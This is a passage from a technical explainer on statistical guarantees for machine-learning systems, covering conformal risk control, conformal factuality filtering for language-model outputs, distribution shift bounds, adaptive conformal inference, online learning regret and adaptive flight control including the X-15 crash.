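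Some losses can rise with caution, and for these the rule can fail by almost any amount. Angelopoulos and colleagues repair this by replacing the loss at each setting with the worst loss at that or any more cautious setting, but this works well only if the original loss nearly always falls as caution increases. Two later papers give other conditions. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) obtains guarantees when there are many calibration cases relative to the number of settings. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) splits the original proof into two steps, showing that a monotone loss makes the choice of setting stable and that this stability controls the risk, so other stable procedures can also get a guarantee.

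Learn Then Test, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021) set out in *Learn then Test*, needs no monotone loss. The company lists N candidate settings before looking at the calibration data. For each one it tests the hypothesis that the setting's risk is above α. The test produces a p-value, which bounds the probability of seeing a calibration risk this low if the hypothesis were true. A simple version, which *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) writes out as an algorithm, comes from Hoeffding's inequality:

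p = exp( −2n(α − R̂)² ) when R̂ is below α, and 1 otherwise.

When testing N settings, the company can apply the Bonferroni correction, a form of the union bound, by accepting only those with a p-value of at most δ/N. With probability at least 1 − δ, every accepted setting then has a risk of at most α, and the company may use the same data to choose among them. With 1,000 calibration cases, α = 10% and δ = 5%, a setting tested alone passes if its observed risk is at most 6.1%. For 100 settings, the limit falls to 3.8%.

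Fixed-sequence testing avoids this penalty. The company orders the settings in advance, most promising first, and tests each one at the full level δ until one fails. A bad setting can be accepted only if the first bad one in the sequence passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. The 6.1% limit then applies to all 100 candidates, but if one fails early, any good settings after it go untested.

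Learn Then Test gives a stronger guarantee than conformal risk control because the guarantee covers the setting the company actually uses, not just the average over possible calibration sets. But it requires i.i.d. data and leaves a wider margin below the target.

### Letting the system abstain

In selective prediction, the filter gives a verdict only when its confidence exceeds a threshold and passes other messages to a moderator. The company wants to limit the error rate among the verdicts the filter gives. Raising the threshold usually lowers this rate, but can increase it by removing proportionally more right verdicts than wrong ones. Because the loss isn't monotone, Learn Then Test is the natural method.

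Suppose the company tries 100 thresholds on 1,000 labelled messages and wants 95% confidence that at most 5% of automatic verdicts are wrong. At one threshold, the filter decides 600 messages and gets 12 wrong. If its true error rate on such messages were 5%, the exact binomial probability of 12 or fewer errors would be about 0.00013. This is below the Bonferroni limit of 0.0005, so the threshold passes, and moderators handle the other 40% of messages. In an experiment on ImageNet photographs, Angelopoulos and colleagues used 5,000 calibration images to look for thresholds with at most 15% error among the answers, at 90% confidence. They discarded any threshold at which the model answered fewer than 25 images. A company could use the same method to test another rule for abstaining, the agreement check in Kalai's SimpleQA experiment.

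Acting whenever a prediction set contains only one class doesn't guarantee the same result, because 90% coverage applies to all messages together, and the single-class sets can be wrong more than 10% of the time. If 60% of the sets contain one class and all the misses fall among them, one in six of those single-class sets is wrong.

### Answer sets from language models

Multiple-choice questions fit the original method directly. *Empirical Bayes Conformal Prediction for Vision and Language Models* (2026) reports average set sizes for four fairly small models, ranging from 2.07 options for Qwen 7B to 2.56 for LLaMA 3B with ordinary conformal prediction. A modified score reduced these to 1.94 and 2.39. Sets were much larger for some subjects in MMLU, a collection of four-option exam questions. With a 5% error rate, the modified method averaged 3.68 options for computer security and 3.80 for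 high-school computer science. The useless coin toss from the impossibility proof would do just as well on high-school computer science, since returning all four options 95% of the time and none otherwise also averages 3.80.

For open questions, nobody can list all possible answers. Researchers usually sample several answers from the model, group those with the same meaning, and form a set from the groups with good enough scores. In *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026), an error means that no answer in the set matches the reference answer. Multiple-choice answers must match exactly, while answers to open questions only need to have the same meaning.

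Sampling limits the coverage that calibration can achieve, and *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) calls this limit the matchability ceiling. If the samples include a right answer for only 80% of questions, no threshold can give 90% coverage. For the other 20%, the true answer's score is in effect infinite, so the 900th smallest of the 999 calibration scores will almost certainly be infinite too. The system would then have to return every possible answer, which it can't do with only a list of samples.

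### Removing doubtful claims

A user who asks for a biography wants one text rather than a set of texts. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) connect single texts to prediction sets by associating each text with the set of all statements that would imply it. The text is correct exactly when this set contains the reference answer. A vague text has a larger set than a specific one, so making a text less specific is like enlarging a prediction set.

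Their method breaks a response into separate claims, gives each a confidence score, and removes claims below a threshold. Suppose a calibration response has five claims, with confidences of 0.95, 0.90, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.30, and the third and fifth are false. A threshold just above 0.70 removes both false claims, but also the true claim at 0.60. For each of the n calibration responses, the method finds the lowest threshold that removes every false claim. It then takes the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest of these n thresholds and applies it to new responses. By the rank argument, the probability that every remaining claim in a new response is correct is at least 1 − α.

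Mohri and Hashimoto tested this on GPT-4. The share of fully correct outputs rose from 30% to 80% on FActScore (a set of biographies), from 78% to 93% on NaturalQuestions (a question set), and from 75% to 95% on mathematics problems. Most of the claims remained in the outputs. To reach 80% on FActScore by withholding whole responses, the system would have had to withhold at least half of them.

An empty response counts as correct, however, because it contains no false claims, so a system can always meet the target by deleting everything. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) therefore judges filtered responses that meet the target by how many claims remain. For systems that look up documents before answering, *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) adds measures such as the share of non-empty responses and whether the remaining text is sufficient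 to answer the question. It found that highly factual responses can still be of little use. Better scores help, and they need not take much compute, since small models trained to check whether a document supports a claim consistently did better than large language models asked for their confidence.

A 10% error rate also means different things in different papers. Mohri and Hashimoto count a response with 20 claims as an error if even one claim is false. *IntroConformal* (2026), which covers models that describe images, controls the expected share of false claims among those kept, so a response with one false claim out of 20 counts as 5% in the average. The share counts as zero when no claims remain. Removing a true claim can raise the share, so the original theorem for conformal risk control doesn't cover it without one of the repairs above.

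The method also needs a judge to decide which claims are true. The theorem holds for any judge, but its guarantee is about that judge's verdicts. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) suggests using a model that checks each claim against a reference and applies a fixed cut-off to decide whether the claim is correct. If 3% of filtered responses contain a false claim but pass the judge anyway, a 90% guarantee becomes an 87% guarantee of actual correctness.

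Deleting claims works badly for reasoning, where later steps depend on earlier ones. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) builds a graph of which claims depend on which and keeps a claim only along with the claims that support it, so that the remaining steps form a coherent argument. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) objects that the guarantee assumes access to the true dependencies, which may be unavailable in practice. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) samples whole responses from the model, restricted to those whose claims score above a threshold set by calibration. These responses were more useful than filtered ones at the same level of factuality, especially when claims depended heavily on each other.

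All these guarantees average over prompts, so a model could meet its target on history questions and miss it on medical ones. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes a 2024 extension by Cherian and colleagues that gives guarantees for subgroups of prompts. In the study of document-retrieval systems, claim filtering was also not robust when the prompts came from a different distribution or the retrieved documents included irrelevant ones.

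## What is left of a guarantee when the data change?

A held-out test and a conformal threshold both depend on future messages coming from the same population as the labelled ones. But real messages change with the news and the people who send them. Any difference between the data used to compute a guarantee and the data encountered in use is called a distribution shift. How much of the guarantee still holds depends on what has changed.

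### Kinds of shift

Covariate shift changes how common each input is, but the correct label for a given input stays the same. Suppose the messaging company expands into a region where half the messages are in the dialect, instead of a fifth. Its prediction sets still have 98% coverage for standard English and 58% for the dialect, but total coverage falls from 90% to 78%.

Label shift changes how common each label is, but not what the messages within each class look like. Suppose a filter catches 90% of unsafe messages and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. If 3% of messages are unsafe, 36% of its flags are right. If a wave of abuse raises the unsafe share to 10%, 67% of its flags are right. The error rate only rises from 5.15% to 5.5%, so a certificate for the error rate would still be roughly correct, but a moderator's idea of how often flags are right would be badly out of date.

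The relation between input and label can also change. A harmless phrase may become a code word for a weapon, or the company may rewrite its policy. The same message then needs a different label, so the old labels are evidence for the wrong answer.

Sometimes the system's own decisions cause the shift. Once the filter blocks a word, people who want to send threats spell it differently. Juan Perdomo and colleagues named this performative prediction in 2020. The risk then depends on both the model's answers and the data that people produce in response to it, so a test set collected before release can't represent the messages that follow. Perdomo and colleagues showed that repeated retraining converges if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the data change little enough in response to the model, though not necessarily to the best model.

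### Error in a new domain

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked what a low error rate in one population implies about another. They call the population with plentiful labels the source domain and the new one the target domain. One of their examples is a spam filter trained on many users' e-mail and then given to a new user. For two-class problems, every model h in the hypothesis class satisfies

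R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + D + λ,

where R_S and R_T are the risks in the source and target domains. To find D, take two models from the class and compare how often they disagree on source inputs with how often they disagree on target inputs. D is the largest difference between these two rates for any pair. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source risk and target risk that any single model in the class can achieve.

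The proof compares h with the model h* that achieves this lowest sum. On the target, h can be wrong only if h* is wrong or the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on the target is at most D higher than on the source. On the source, they can disagree only if one of them is wrong, so that rate is at most R_S(h) + R_S(h*). The risk of h on the target is therefore at most R_S(h) + D + λ, where λ is the sum of the risks of h* on the source and target.

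Engineers can estimate D without labels by training a classifier, chosen from the class of such disagreements, to tell old messages from new ones. If the best one misclassifies 40% of each kind, D is 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2. A filter with a 5% source error then has a bound of 25% plus λ, even though the old and new messages are hard to tell apart. Estimating D from 100,000 unlabelled messages from each domain, with 95% confidence, adds a further 6.7 percentage points to the bound for a class of thresholds and 198 points for a class with a VC dimension of 1,000.

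λ is the harder problem. Suppose two worlds have the same labelled old messages and the same unlabelled new ones, and the new messages follow the old distribution exactly, so D is 0. In the first world, the labelling rule hasn't changed, so a filter with a 5% source error also has a 5% target error, and λ is at most 10%. In the second, every new label is reversed, so the same filter has a 95% target error. There λ is exactly 100%, because any model that is right about a message in one domain is wrong about it in the other. The company's data are identical in both worlds, so the company cannot calculate λ from them.

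A complete reversal of the labels is far-fetched, but a new code word reverses a few of them in the same way. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that quantifying this term usually takes at least some labelled target data. When λ is large, a model with low source risk must have high target risk, because no model in the class has a sum of risks below λ and so R_T(h) is at least λ − R_S(h). *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) warns that a source-trained classifier can then never be approximately correct in the target domain.

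The theorem is therefore more useful for explaining when transfer can work than for certifying a system. If the company can label a few hundred new messages, it can test the filter on them and apply Hoeffding's inequality, without needing to know D or λ. The company could also train on new labels. Ben-David and colleagues analyse a learner that minimises a weighted average of the source and target error rates, with weight a on the target. For any model, this average differs from the target risk by at most (1 − a)(D + λ), so the distance between the domains matters less as the company gives the new labels more weight.

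### Reweighting old cases

If only the mix of inputs has changed, old labels are still useful. Let P(x) be the old probability of message x and Q(x) the new one. The company counts each old case in proportion to the likelihood ratio w(x) = Q(x)/P(x). The old average then estimates the new risk, because

Σ P(x) w(x) loss(x) = Σ Q(x) loss(x).

When the dialect's share of messages rises from 20% to 50%, each dialect message gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and each standard English message gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625.

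In 2019 Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues extended this idea to conformal prediction. They set the threshold at the score below which 90% of the total weight lies, instead of 90% of the cases, and placed the new case's own weight at infinity. This restores 90% coverage under covariate shift. For label shift, later researchers used the ratio of new to old class frequencies as the weight.

Unequal weights reduce the effective sample size, which is roughly (Σw)²/Σw². In the dialect example, 1,000 old messages count as about 640. No weighting can make up for a kind of new message that never appeared among the old ones. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, also note that the method needs the ratio exactly or to a good approximation. That is hard to get when each input has thousands of features.

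Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, study a case in which reweighting inputs is generally not enough. Each class stays as common as before, but the inputs within it look different, for example because the camera has become noisier. The new images have no labels, so engineers calibrate using the classifier's own answers as labels. This calibration is optimistic because the classifier's top answer always has the best score. With the score used in the paper, the prediction sets contain at most one answer, so coverage can't exceed the classifier's accuracy.

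Siahkali and colleagues therefore replace the classifier's answer with a random label when the classifier is uncertain, which raises the threshold and enlarges the sets. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results for a coverage target of 80%, with the average number of answers per set in brackets.

| Noise level | Old labelled images | Classifier's own answers | Partly random labels | New labelled images |
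|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 75.9% (0.91) | 70.0% (0.79) | 90.1% (1.46) | 80.2% (1.02) |
| 0.9 | 51.5% (0.86) | 49.5% (0.80) | 90.9% (3.84) | 79.8% (2.34) |
| 1.5 | 30.0% (0.83) | 29.1% (0.79) | 78.4% (4.84) | 80.0% (5.06) |

Partly random labels helped a great deal, but coverage exceeded the target at two noise levels and was only 52.5% on the noisiest handwritten digits. Calibration on new labelled images brought coverage within half a percentage point of the target at every noise level in the table. Even then, the guarantee didn't ensure useful answers, since at the highest noise level the prediction sets contained half of the ten classes.

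### Coverage without exchangeability

Barber and colleagues ask how much coverage is lost when nobody knows what kind of shift is happening. Their measure is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Let Z be the list of n calibration cases followed by the new case, and let Zⁱ be the same list with the new case and the i-th case swapped. If the company gives case i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, fixed in advance, then

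coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ w̃ᵢ d(Z, Zⁱ), where w̃ᵢ = wᵢ / (1 + Σ wⱼ).

For exchangeable data, swapping two cases does not change the joint distribution, so every distance is 0 and the full guarantee holds for any weights. For independent cases, d(Z, Zⁱ) is at most twice the distance between the distributions of case i and the new case. The company should therefore give low weights to cases that are likely to be out of date.

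Suppose the distribution drifts by at most 0.0001 in total variation with each message. With 1,000 equally weighted calibration messages, the bound allows a loss of 10 percentage points of coverage. If each message instead counts 1% less than the one after it, the loss is at most 2 × 0.0001/0.01, or 2 points. After a sudden change, the bound with these same weights allows a loss of 37 points after 100 new messages and 5 points after 300. Discounting old messages faster would shorten the recovery, but the threshold would then depend on fewer messages. Giving every old message zero weight loses no coverage, because the system then returns every possible answer.

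Barber and colleagues tested the method on Australian electricity records from 1996 to 1999, predicting transfers between two states at 3,444 points in time. With a 90% target, ordinary conformal prediction had 85.2% coverage, and most of the shortfall came in a long middle stretch when transfers were noisier. Discounting old cases raised coverage to 89.0%. When they randomly shuffled the records, which makes them exchangeable, the ordinary method had 89.9% coverage, so the order of the data explains the shortfall. They also imitated election night by using US counties in the Eastern time zone to predict vote changes in the rest of the country, and the ordinary method had 74.3% coverage.

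The bound holds without any assumption about the data, but the company needs an assumption to calculate it, because the distances are unknown. In the example, the 2-point figure came from assuming a maximum speed of drift. If the next message comes from a population unlike anything before it, no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions.

### Adjusting after every outcome

A system that learns the right answer soon after each prediction can correct itself. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced adaptive conformal inference (ACI) in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). At round t, the system builds its prediction set with a working error level αₜ in place of the target α. It then sets eₜ to 1 if the set missed the true answer and to 0 if not, and updates

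αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − eₜ).

With α = 0.1 and a step size γ of 0.02, a miss lowers the working level by 0.018, which makes the next set larger. A hit raises it by 0.002, so nine hits cancel one miss.

To find the long-run miss rate, add up the updates over T rounds. Every working level except the first and the last cancels, leaving

αₜ₊₁ − α₁ = γ(Tα − number of misses), with t = T.

Dividing by γT shows that the miss rate differs from α by (α₁ − αₜ₊₁)/(γT). The working level can't go far. Below 0, the system returns every possible answer, so it can't miss and the level rises. Above 1, it returns the empty set, so it must miss and the level falls. Each step is smaller than γ, so the level stays between −γ and 1 + γ, and

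| miss rate − α | ≤ ( max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ ) / (γT).

With α₁ = 0.1, step size γ = 0.02 and 1,000 rounds, the right-hand side is 0.92/20 = 0.046, so the miss rate must lie between 5.4% and 14.6%. After 10,000 rounds, it must be within half a percentage point of 10%. The argument uses no probability, so it holds even if an opponent chooses the messages. A larger step size gives a tighter bound but makes the sets vary more. With γ = 0.2, one miss takes the working level from 0.1 to −0.08, and the system returns every possible answer for at least four rounds.

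ACI also needs the true label after every prediction. For the message filter, a moderator would have to check every message, including the ones the filter lets through. If moderators see only flagged messages, the system gets no labels for the threats it missed.

### Meeting the target with useless sets

A filter could ignore its messages, return all four classes nine times, return the empty set once, and repeat. After every tenth message, its miss rate would be exactly 10%, whatever the data. This would satisfy the long-run bound more tightly than ACI does.

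The bound allows this because it depends only on the sequence of hits and misses. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) uses the same fact. It changes how the sets are built but leaves the update rule alone, so it keeps ACI's guarantee. Coverage can also be poor for a week even when the long-run average is on target. Gibbs and Candès's follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), gives a method whose coverage is close to the target over any local stretch of time. Its long-run coverage becomes exact if two of its settings shrink to zero, but Gibbs and Candès recommend this only when the size of the shift is known to be steady.

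Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) prove in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* that a tight long-run bound does harm when the data are not changing. If each prediction set had exactly a 10% chance of missing, the number of misses over a million i.i.d. messages would typically differ from 100,000 by about 300, by chance alone. But ACI with γ = 0.02 keeps the total within 46 of its target however long it runs. It can do this only by repeatedly making sets too large or too small to compensate for chance.

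Gui and colleagues require the miss rate over T rounds to stay within κT^(−β) of the target, so a larger β is a stricter rule. They count the rounds in which either the system or a perfectly calibrated one misses, but not both. For i.i.d. data, the lowest achievable count grows as √T when β is at most 1/2, because any system has to learn the right threshold. For stricter rules it grows as T^β. ACI with a constant step size enforces the strictest case, β = 1, where the count grows in proportion to T and the share of rounds in disagreement does not shrink to zero.

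Their own algorithm reaches the best rate. It uses ordinary split conformal prediction, except that it returns every possible answer when one more miss would break the rule, and the empty set when one more hit would. When β is below 1/2 and the data are i.i.d., the expected number of these interventions stays bounded. This works well for stable data, but if the data change, the algorithm may satisfy the rule by returning the useless sets described above. Gui and colleagues leave open how to keep sets informative under drift.

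### A sepsis alarm in another hospital

Epic, a US supplier of hospital record systems, sells a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation of it on about 27,700 patients. The model gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than one without it 63% of the time, compared with the 76% to 83% Epic had reported and the 50% expected from guessing. At the alert threshold the hospital used, the model missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital stays.

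Some of the difference arose because the study defined sepsis differently from Epic, not because the patients were new. But a guarantee for the wrong definition of sepsis is no more useful to a hospital deciding whether to trust the alarm than a guarantee for the wrong population. In 2022 the news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model and was advising hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before use.

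A second Michigan study, published in 2024, suggested another reason why the original model transferred badly. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when predictions from the whole hospital stay were included. This fell to 62% for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% for those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. The model seems to have relied partly on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. Those signs depend on local habits and would change again if doctors began to wait for the alarm.

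### Eight models in the same pandemic

*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) compared eight models that went through the same disruption. Each predicted one field in a company's supply-chain records, such as the payment terms of an order. The training data ended in February 2020, the calibration data came from February to July 2020, and the test data came later. Lee aimed for 90% coverage and repeated each experiment with 50 random seeds. The last column gives the most important input's share of the model's total feature importance.

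| Field to predict | Coverage, February–July 2020 | Coverage, after July 2020 | Share of top input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 90.8% | 13.7% | 54.2% |
| Shipping conditions | 93.5% | 21.8% | 50.7% |
| Shipping point | 91.2% | 72.7% | 48.8% |
| Sales group | 83.6% | 12.4% | 47.3% |
| Sales office | 99.9% | 99.9% | 42.6% |
| Delivery terms, per item | 95.0% | 83.7% | 28.9% |
| Plant | 92.0% | 81.4% | 23.9% |
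| Delivery terms, per order | 95.5% | 87.0% | 23.7% |

Each calibration set had at least 35,737 cases, so bad luck in calibration can't explain coverage losses of more than 70 points. Three standard measures of shift flagged all eight tasks, but the size of the measured shift was almost unrelated to the loss of coverage, with rank correlations of at most 0.19. A company relying on these alarms would have had no reason to worry more about payment terms than about sales offices. Lee also used a lenient threshold for one of the three measures, the population stability index, counting any value above 0.002 as a detection when the conventional alarm level is 0.1.

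Lee proposes the share of the top input as a warning available before release. Its rank correlation with the loss of coverage was 0.83 on these eight tasks and 0.85 when eight tasks from other fields were added. The evidence is still thin. Lee chose this measure from five candidates, and after correcting for that choice, the result on the original eight tasks was borderline. The correlation was also much weaker for other kinds of model: 0.30 for random forests and 0.43 for neural networks.

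Part of the drop in coverage may have come from two of the three worst models relying mainly on the sales document number. That number hardly ever recurs from one period to the next, so a model that relies on it is fragile in any year. The pandemic also seems to have mattered, because coverage fell far less in a comparison that used only data from 2018 and 2019.

ACI raised coverage by 48 to 72 percentage points on the three worst tasks, as expected from its theorem. But its sets for the sales group contained 74% to 89% of the 459 possible answers. Lee found only the sets for shipping conditions usable, and even those contained about 30% of the 45 options. Quarterly retraining was not a reliable fix either. It raised coverage for shipping conditions by 19 points in a single run, but for the sales group only from 0% to 2.2%.

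### Auditing with fresh labels

If the size of a shift doesn't predict the damage, engineers can try to predict the damage directly. In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) leave the old model unchanged and collect a small labelled sample from the new population. They use half of the sample to train an audit model, which predicts whether the old model's answer to a given input is right. This is easier than retraining the old model and requires no assumption about the kind of shift.

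The other half of the sample is for calibration. In one version of the method, the audit model's estimate replaces the old model's confidence. If the filter labels a message unsafe and the audit model estimates a 70% chance that the label is right, the new probabilities are 70% unsafe and 30% safe. Standard conformal prediction then turns these probabilities into sets. Coverage on the new population is at least 90% even if the audit model is poor, because the calibration messages and future messages are again exchangeable.

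A second version groups inputs by the audit model's estimate, for example above and below 70%, and guarantees coverage within each group. This protects users whose messages the old model handles badly, provided the audit model can identify them. Zhou and colleagues bound the drop in coverage when it can't. Suppose the old model is truly unreliable on 20% of messages, and the audit model puts 2% of all messages in the wrong group. Guaranteed coverage for that 20% then falls by 1.1 × 0.02/0.2, or 11 points, from 90% to 79%.

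The company still has to pay for labels, and a small sample gives a rough threshold. With 200 labelled messages, only about 100 are left for calibration. If the messages change again, the company needs another sample.

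## Can a system that keeps learning in use be guaranteed to behave?

Adaptive conformal inference learns in use but adjusts only one number, the working error level. Online learning is the general study of systems that update after every case. Its guarantees also need no assumption about where the data come from, but they compare the system with a set of alternatives instead of ensuring a fixed error rate.

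### Choosing among filters as the results come in

Suppose the messaging company has N filters and relies on one of them for each message. A moderator then labels the message, so the company learns which filters were right. The company's regret after T messages is its total loss minus that of the single filter with the lowest total loss. The exponential-weights algorithm, also known as Hedge, keeps regret small. Elad Hazan's textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) sets out the algorithm in a few steps.

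1. Give every filter a weight of 1.
2. For each message, pick a filter at random, with probability proportional to its weight.
3. When the label arrives, multiply each filter's weight by exp(−η × its loss), where η is a fixed learning rate.

If every loss lies between 0 and 1 and η = √(8 ln N / T), the expected regret is at most √((T/2) ln N). *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) gives the bound in this form.

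The proof follows W, the sum of the weights. In each round W shrinks by a factor equal to the average of exp(−η × loss) over the random choice of filter. By the same fact about bounded quantities that Hoeffding's proof used, this factor is at most exp(−η × expected loss + η²/8). W starts at N, so after T rounds it is at most N exp(−ηL + Tη²/8), where L is the company's total expected loss. But W can't be smaller than the weight of the best filter alone, which is exp(−ηL*), where L* is that filter's total loss. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

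L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8,

and the chosen η makes the right-hand side as small as possible.

With 10 filters and 10,000 messages, η is about 0.043, so each error reduces a filter's weight by about 4%. The regret is at most √(5,000 × 2.303), or about 107, which is 1.1% of the number of messages. With a million filters, it would be at most 263. The lecture notes *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) give a simpler proof of a bound twice as large, and note that the tighter analysis matches a lower bound, so no algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

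Low regret does not ensure good performance when every option is bad. If the best of the ten filters misclassifies 40% of messages, the company's error rate can still be as high as 41.1% under the guarantee.

The best single filter can also be a poor standard when the data change. Suppose one filter is right about each of the first 5,000 messages and wrong about each of the next 5,000, because senders have changed their spelling. A second filter is the reverse. Either filter alone makes 5,000 errors. Hedge soon picks the first filter consistently and makes about 30 errors in the first half. That filter's lead is then so large that Hedge keeps picking it for almost all of the second half and makes about 4,970 more errors. The regret is close to zero, even though nearly every answer in the second half was wrong. Some later algorithms also keep regret low over every shorter stretch, which prevents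 this failure but not the one where all the filters are bad.

### A controller that adjusts itself

In this theory, a wrong verdict on one message does not change the next message, but a machine's controller affects the state it must handle next, so a small mistake can grow. The main guarantee of adaptive control, the branch of engineering that adjusts a controller while the machine is running, is that the machine stays stable.

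Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, study the simplest case. The plant, as control engineers call the machine, has a single state x and obeys

dx/dt = ax + u.

For example, x could be an aircraft's rate of roll and u the command to its control surfaces. The coefficient a depends on speed and air density, and nobody knows its value. If a is positive, a small roll rate grows by itself. The engineers want x to follow a reference model, dx_m/dt = a_m x_m + r, where r is the pilot's instruction and a_m is a negative number they choose.

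The control law is u = θx + r. If θ had the value θ* = a_m − a, the plant would behave exactly like the model, but the engineers can't calculate θ* without knowing a. So the controller starts with a guess and changes it according to the update law

dθ/dt = −γex, where e = x − x_m is the tracking error

and γ is a positive number that sets the speed of learning. Subtracting the model's equation from the plant's gives de/dt = a_m e + (θ − θ*)x.

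To show that the error vanishes, engineers look for a Lyapunov function, a quantity like energy that can never increase while the system runs. Here it is

V = e²/2 + (θ − θ*)²/(2γ).

The rate of change of V is e(de/dt) + (θ − θ*)(dθ/dt)/γ. Substituting the two equations above gives a_m e² + (θ − θ*)xe − (θ − θ*)ex. The last two terms cancel, leaving a_m e², which is never positive. V therefore never increases, so e and θ stay bounded. V also can't fall below zero, so the total of e² over all time is at most V(0)/|a_m|. If the pilot's instructions are bounded, e can't change arbitrarily fast. Because the total of e² is finite, the tracking error e must then shrink to zero, whatever the value of a.

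The controller need not learn the right θ. For example, if a = 2 and a_m = −1, the right value is θ* = −3. Suppose the pilot wants no roll, so r and x_m are both 0, and the system starts at x = 1 and θ = 0, with γ = 1. The equations become dx/dt = (2 + θ)x and dθ/dt = −x², so x² + (θ + 2)² keeps its starting value of 5. The roll rate first rises to 2.24, then falls to 0. Once the roll has stopped, the controller has no data left to learn from, so θ settles at −4.24 instead of −3. If x had started at 3, θ would have settled at −5.61.

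The signals force θ towards θ* only if they keep carrying information, a condition called persistent excitation. With one unknown coefficient, a constant non-zero instruction is enough, because x then settles at a non-zero value, where the error can stay at zero only if θ = θ*. With more unknowns, the instructions must vary in more ways. Good tracking is therefore weak evidence that the controller has learned the plant accurately, since it may have learned just enough for the manoeuvres the pilot has asked for so far.

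### The X-15 and the missing dynamics

On 15 November 1967 an X-15, a US rocket plane, broke up during its descent and killed its pilot, Michael Adams. Its adaptive flight controller, made by Honeywell, kept its gain (the strength of its response to an error) as high as it could without causing oscillation. After an electrical disturbance, the plane drifted off its heading and went into a spin at about five times the speed of sound. It came out of the spin, but the controller then got stuck in an oscillation that prevented it from lowering its gain as the air thickened. The plane pitched more and more violently until the airframe failed.

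The controller was only one of several causes of the crash, and it predated the general stability proofs of around 1980, so the crash is not a counterexample to them. Charles Rohrs and colleagues challenged the proofs more directly, in work published in full in 1985. They simulated adaptive schemes that had stability proofs and found that the schemes became unstable when the plant had fast dynamics that the designer's model left out. Either a rapidly varying instruction or a small, persistent disturbance could trigger the instability. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) cites similar examples going back to 1979.

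The one-dimensional plant shows how this happens. Let k = −θ, so that a larger k means stronger feedback. With no outside instruction, the plant obeys dx/dt = (a − k)x. This model is stable for every k above a, so increasing the feedback never destabilizes it. But a real command passes through motors and hydraulics, which take time to respond. With the lag from Rohrs's example and a = −1, the formula that Hussain and colleagues derive gives a stable loop only for k below about 34.

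Sensor errors can push k over that limit. If the pilot wants no roll, the update law is dk/dt = γy², where y is the measured rate of roll, so k can only rise. In the ideal case, y goes to zero and k stops rising. But if the sensor's error swings between −0.1 and 0.1 about two and a half times a second, k never stops rising. With γ = 1 and k starting at 0, k passes 34 after roughly 40 minutes. The aircraft flies well until then, so a half-hour flight test would not reveal the problem, but afterward the aircraft begins to oscillate more and more widely.

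### Repairs to the update law

Rohrs's result showed that the proofs' conclusion was fragile, although it did not show a mistake in the proofs. Engineers responded with changes to the update law that stop or limit this drift.

| Change | How it works | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Dead zone | Stops updating while the error is small | On its own, proven robust only for limited starting errors and disturbances |
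| Normalisation | Divides the update by a measure of signal size | Slows learning when signals are large |
| Projection | Keeps θ within fixed limits | Needs a known bound on the right value |
| σ-modification | Constantly pulls θ back towards zero | The remaining error depends on the unknown coefficient |

According to *DADS Under Unknown Input Coefficients* (2025), σ-modification is the only standard change to the update law that needs no known bound on the parameter. *Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and Robustness of Adaptive Control* (2024) describes its drawbacks. Engineers can choose how fast the system converges but not how close to the target it ends up, and its behaviour on the way there can be poor. The resulting θ is also not a reliable estimate of the parameter. DADS, the scheme in the 2025 paper, combines a dead zone with extra damping and a single adjustable gain.

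Hussain and colleagues analyse projection. Suppose the engineers know that a lies between −1 and 1, and they choose a_m = −3. The right value of k then lies between 2 and 4. With Rohrs's lag, the loop is stable at any k from 4 up to about 26 for every a in that range, so a limit of 5 is far below the value at which the loop becomes unstable. The proof shows that if the error becomes large, the update law soon drives k to its limit. The loop then behaves almost like a fixed, stable system, and the error falls again. The error therefore stays bounded for any bounded instruction and any starting state, provided θ starts within its limits.

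This conclusion is weaker than the original because the error no longer has to vanish, but it is more useful because it holds despite a kind of imperfection that real machines have. The engineers still need to know something about the dynamics they left out. If the lag were several times longer, the system might be unstable even with a limit of 5.

### Agents that rewrite themselves

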